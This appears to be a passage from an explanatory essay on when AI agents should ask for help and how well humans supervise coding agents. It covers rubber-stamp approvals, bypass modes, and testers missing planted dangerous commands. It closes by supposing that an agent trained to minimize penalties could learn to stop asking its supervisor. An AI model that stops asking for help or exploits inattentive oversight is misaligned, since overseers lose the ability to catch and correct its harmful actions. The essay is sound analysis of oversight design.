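Signs that an answer may be wrong can also appear while a model is still writing it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats asking as an optimal-stopping problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between stopping and collecting more information. In the paper's setup, a small language model can hand its task to a stronger one. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the system updates its estimate of the probability that the small model's answer will be correct. It learns this estimate from past answers and from signals such as the small model's uncertainty about each token.

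Suppose that the stronger model succeeds with probability q, a handover costs H, a wrong answer costs L, and the small model has m tokens left at a cost of c each. Handing over has an expected cost of H + (1 − q)L, and finishing alone costs mc + (1 − B)L. If these were the only choices, the small model should hand over when:

B < q − H/L + mc/L

In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.9, H is 0.15, L is 1, c is 0.002 and an answer has 40 tokens. The threshold is 0.828 after the first token and 0.75 after the last. Because the small model succeeds only 60% of the time, this rule hands over 62% of tasks after a single token.

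That is too early, because the small model could write another token and then decide with more evidence. The optimal policy, which is computed backward from the last token, accounts for this. Shaikh proves that it still has one threshold for each step if the signals are independent given whether the answer will be right. In the simulation, the threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last token, when it jumps to 0.75. This policy hands over 40% of tasks and gets 96.0% right, while the simpler rule hands over 68% and gets 93.4% right.

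The result depends on B being accurate. Shaikh proves that, with the simpler rule's threshold, the extra expected cost at any step is at most L times the average error in B. When 30% of failing answers produced the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model also asked for help less often, although it needed help just as much.

Shaikh also tested a simpler version on 257 programming tasks with two Qwen2.5-Coder models. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks, and the large one alone solved 80.9%. Handing over to the large model whenever B fell below 0.5 solved 74.7%, and the two models together generated about as many tokens as the small model would have alone. Because the threshold was fixed, this experiment doesn't test the optimal policy.

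The helper in Shaikh's work is another model. If the helper were a person, H would be larger and q would depend on how carefully the person looked. If q fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the threshold at the last token would fall from 0.75 to 0.35, so the agent should ask much less often.

### How closely people check coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzes millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's public API. New users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to a summary by Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

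*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* describes this as a change from reviewing each action to intervening when needed. In the competence-aware system's terms, these users move from verified to supervised autonomy. The higher interruption rate suggests that many still watch the agent. But an agent that doesn't stop for approval may do more in each turn, which gives the user more to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who try the product a few times.

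Users rarely reject individual actions, but they reject plans more often. Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March, but rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. Many users had also reduced the number of prompts. About 48% of active command-line users had written rules that allowed any command or were practically equivalent, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

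A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous and users approve all the safe ones. A user who catches 95% of the dangerous commands approves 99.9% of all commands, and a user who catches 13.6% approves 99.99%. Their approval rates are almost the same, but the first user lets through 0.5 dangerous commands on average and the second lets through 8.6.

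The 13.6% comes from an experiment that measured attention more directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers rejected it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

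This is strong evidence that people can miss even obvious dangers when they approve actions one by one. The exact rates may not apply to ordinary work, because the testers used a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Some of those who reached 50 prompts quickly may have been clicking through from the start. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and used the results to justify a new default.

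Anthropic's data from real sessions are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Code review may follow a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code, found that approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points with longer use while comments fell by 22%, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). Reviewers may have become less careful, but the agents' code may also have improved.

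Overall, these supervisors vary in how attentive they are and how they respond. The competence-aware system's convergence theorem assumes that response probabilities stay the same in a given state, but the testers' results suggest that they change with the number of earlier prompts. A designer could add that number to the state. The classifier fits the assumption better, because its block rate didn't change with the length of the session.

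### How routine approval raises the level

An agent can be at the verified level according to its settings and still act almost without supervision. With the 5% rejection rate from late in the sessions, the competence-aware system's transition function for a dangerous command under verified autonomy is:

T̄ = 0.95 × T(s, a, s′) + 0.05 × [s = s′]

For 95% of dangerous commands, verified autonomy therefore has the same result as unsupervised autonomy, but it also takes the user's time. Answering 10,000 prompts at five seconds each would take about 14 hours, and a user who caught 13.6% of the 10 dangerous commands would stop one or two.

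In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose classifying agents by what supervisors actually do. Their tier T2 requires a person to approve every material action. If the logs show that people approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3, the tier for agents that handle the whole task and ask for help when uncertain. The evidence includes how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject proposals, and how many planted errors they catch. The last is the best measure, because a supervisor can spend a long time on an approval prompt without reading it.

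Even T3 may be too generous a label, because it still relies on a person to help when the agent asks. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that people who monitor a capable system tend to become slow and disengaged. They suggest that an agent that acts without human approval but has a well-tested way to stop safely can be less dangerous than one with an unreliable human backup.

Inattention also makes asking less worthwhile for the agent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold assumes that the person always corrects a mistake. If the person catches only a share h of mistakes, asking is worthwhile when:

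h(1 − p)c_w > c_l

If an agent is right 75% of the time and its supervisor catches every mistake, asking is worthwhile only when the penalty for a mistake is more than 4 times the penalty for asking. If the supervisor catches 13.6% of mistakes, as the testers did, the penalty for a mistake must be more than 29 times as large. An agent trained to minimize these penalties could therefore learn to stop asking, as in the smart-lock example from *The Oversight Game*.
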